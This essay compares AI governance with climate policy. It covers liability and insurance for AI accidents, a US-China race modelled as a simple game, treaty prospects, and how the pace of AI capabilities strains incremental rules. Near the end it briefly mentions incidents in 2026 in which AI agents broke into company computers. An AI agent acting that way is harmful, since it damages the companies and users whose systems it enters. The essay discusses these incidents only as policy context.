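Suppose two developers train equally large models, either of which could cause an accident costing $100 billion. A careful developer has reduced the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000, while a careless one accepts 1 in 100. The expected harm is that chance multiplied by the cost, or $10 million for the careful developer and $1 billion for the careless one. A tax on computing power would charge them the same amount. It would slow both down a little and raise money for the government, but it would give neither a reason to run another test.

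Liability gets closer to the harm, because a developer pays only if something goes wrong. Nobody has to measure the risk beforehand. Its weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. If $p$ is the chance of an accident, $D$ is the damage and $A$ is what the company can pay, then

$$\text{expected harm}=p\,D \qquad\qquad \text{expected payment}=p\,\min(D,A)$$

Suppose the careless developer can pay at most $20 billion, and that $300 million of testing would reduce its risk to the careful developer's level. The testing would prevent 0.0099 × $100 billion = $990 million of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost to society. But it would save the developer only 0.0099 × $20 billion = $198 million, so a company that cared only about profit would skip it. Nobody could sue over an accident that killed everyone.

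Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap. An insurer that had to cover the whole $100 billion would charge the careless developer far more, if it could tell the two developers apart. Insurers normally judge risk from records of past losses, which barely exist for AI. Few insurers would also risk $100 billion on one customer. The United States had the same difficulty with nuclear power and passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, which capped the industry's liability and later made reactor owners share the cost of a large accident.

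The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. In one example, a catastrophe would cause $80 billion of damage, more than the developer could pay. If 100 smaller accidents with the same cause happened for every catastrophe, the court would add $800 million to the damages for each smaller accident. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it was still solvent. However, judges and juries would have to guess how many smaller accidents happen for every catastrophe.

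The carbon tax does not transfer to AI, because computing power measures a model's size but is a poor measure of its danger. Liability could partly replace a tax for accidents whose damages a company could afford to pay. It also has a political advantage over a tax, since it needs no new agency, and Hawley and Murphy's proposal on hacks by AI agents already has a sponsor from each party. Business groups would fight hard against Weil's version of liability, however.

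### Whether a treaty would go the way of Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for rich countries, and the US Senate would not accept them. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years, with no penalty for missing it. Barack Obama joined without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has since taken the United States out twice. The pessimistic lesson is that a treaty can get nearly every country to join only if its commitments are weak.

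That happened partly because so many countries had to agree. The United States and China together produce a little under half of the world's carbon dioxide, so a deal between them would leave most of the problem unsolved. But they account for nearly all frontier AI. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and everyone else 13, according to *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express.

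The chip supply is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. A few countries together could restrict or track the hardware for frontier AI, whereas a government can't stop its neighbour from mining coal.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is less hopeful, arguing that AI involves more diverse actors, faster development and more immediate competition than climate change does. The people who use AI are more diverse, but those who train the strongest models currently are not. Competition is the more serious problem, because a country that builds a far stronger AI system might gain a lasting military advantage, while burning more coal gives a country no control over others.

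A small game shows why this matters. Each country either holds back or races. The scores for each outcome are invented, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores higher by racing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. If any race has a probability $q$ of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with −6, racing alone is worth $4(1-q)-6q = 4-10q$, which is less than 3 once $q$ is above 10%. If both governments believed the risk was that high, neither would want to be the first to break an agreement.

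The United States and China would still race if each expected the other to cheat. When China races, the United States gets $1-7q$ by racing and $-6q$ by holding back, so racing is better for any $q$ below 1. A treaty therefore requires that governments believe in the danger and can check on each other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) names much the same requirements for proposed agreements: scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives to comply.

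International talks have produced few of these so far. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park led to voluntary statements, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the one from Paris in February 2025. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), the dialogue would include a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

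The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer, saying only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would widen an existing commitment. Neither agreement limits what companies may build, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in Portuguese).

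Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chip controls could one day help enforce a treaty, but used this way they give China a reason to make its own chips, which would weaken the controls. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

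*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against writing China off. Climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, and it helped derail the Copenhagen summit in 2009, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because China could build a profitable industry by selling solar panels, whereas restraint on AI offers nothing comparable to sell.

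The lesson holds in part. An AI treaty needs far fewer countries than a climate treaty, and the chip supply might make it easier to enforce, but countries would be more tempted to cheat. The obstacles in the United States are the same. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. In 1997 the Senate insisted that developing countries such as China accept limits too, and it would surely do so again. An executive agreement could avoid the Senate, as Paris did, but the next president could leave it just as easily.

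### Whether there is time to start small

Governments have usually tackled environmental problems by adopting a modest rule and tightening it later. The Montreal Protocol worked that way, and the Paris Agreement's five-year rounds follow the same approach. This makes sense if a problem develops slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree Celsius per decade, so a target set five years ago may be too weak, but it still addresses the same problem.

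The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If this trend continued, the length would grow by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ over $T$ months, where $d$ is the doubling time in months.

| Interval | Where it comes from | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Audits in the June 2026 federal draft | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
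| 1 year | UN panel's reports | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | Expiry of the rules in the federal draft | 35 times | 512 times |
| 5 years | New targets under the Paris Agreement | 380 times | About 33,000 times |

Few trends of this kind last for five years at full speed, so the bottom right-hand figure is not a reliable forecast. A system that can work for twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. But even at the slower rate, a three-year law would look dated before it expired, and an IPCC-style assessment would describe systems that people had stopped using.

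Rules could change in response to events instead of on fixed dates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that institutions should collect incident reports and data on how people use AI, and use these to trigger reviews. A law might, for instance, require stricter safeguards once a model passes a specified test of hacking ability. Congress would then need to act only once, but somebody would have to keep the tests up to date, and developers would have a strong interest in how difficult the tests were.

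With both climate change and AI, some mistakes can't be corrected later. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy.

Climate campaigners also created a problem by organising around a deadline. They adopted 1.5°C of warming as a limit, and many people came to think of it as a cliff, though scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain why all was not lost. Dahlgren notes that people who worry about AI talk similarly about a point of no return, when AI systems begin to improve themselves. A campaign that names a year for this will lose credibility if the year passes without it happening. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests focusing on preparations that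 would be useful in any scenario.

The essay also warns that crises achieve less than campaigners hope. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not produce change on the scale of the problem. Following the writer Roman Krznaric, the essay argues that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and ready ideas as well as a crisis, and that AI has the ideas but not yet the movement. The months after the attack on Hugging Face fit this fairly well. However, a crisis can sometimes change policy, as when Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima, and AI incidents are easier to attribute than climate disasters. Opponents of climate policy can always say that there were hurricanes before, but an AI agent breaking into a company's computers has no natural explanation. Companies disclosed several such incidents between July and September 2026, so the public may also get more reminders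 of AI risk than it ever got of warming.

Starting small and tightening later therefore fails as a general plan for frontier AI. A modest first law could still be worth having if it contained triggers that made it stricter without another vote.

### Seven verdicts

| Lesson from climate | What is similar | What is different | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry will manufacture doubt | Rules threaten profits | Leading companies warn of the danger themselves | Holds in part |
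| Remedies can split the parties | Republicans are warier of regulation and treaties | Audits would cost households very little | Holds |
| Scientific assessment builds agreement | Governments need common facts | Experts disagree more, and reports date within months | Holds in part |
| Policies can create their own supporters | Rules would pay for new work | Auditors are few and depend on developers | Fails for now |
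| Governments should price the harm | Developers would not bear the full cost of an accident | Risk has no unit like a tonne of carbon | Fails for a tax, holds in part for liability |
| Treaties end up weak or incomplete | The Senate and China can each prevent a deal | Fewer countries matter, but a race offers more | Holds in part |
| Start with modest rules and tighten them | Some harm is irreversible | Capabilities change within months | Fails |

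### The objection to analogy itself

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists several scholars who think nuclear technology and AI differ too much for comparisons to be useful, and one could say the same of climate. The review answers that an analogy can also show what will not work, and that the differences are often the instructive part. The carbon tax supports this, since it fails to transfer because AI risk has no unit to tax, and that problem points to liability as an alternative. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) defends borrowing from climate policy on the grounds that AI, like the climate, increasingly shows feedback loops, cascading effects and a small chance of extreme outcomes.

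A more damaging objection is that nobody is sure what the climate lessons are. Scholars still disagree about why the 2010 bill failed and what made Republican voters sceptical, and they have only one American history to study. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a lesson is true of climate, and 50% sure that the conditions behind it also hold for AI. They should then be only 30% sure that the analogy supports the lesson for AI, which is more doubt than people usually express when they tell campaigners that AI must not become the next climate change.

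People can also choose an analogy to suit the approach they already favour. Someone who wants quiet negotiations can cite American climate politics, someone who wants a mass movement can cite Britain's Climate Change Act, and someone who wants a treaty can cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Comparing the conditions one by one makes this harder, but it still requires judgement about which conditions matter.

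Direct evidence about AI should count for more than any analogy. Such evidence exists on how remedies divide the parties, because pollsters have asked about AI proposals and legislators have voted on them. There is almost none on treaties or on liability after a catastrophe, so anyone studying those has to rely on comparisons with other fields, and mistakes about them would do the most harm.
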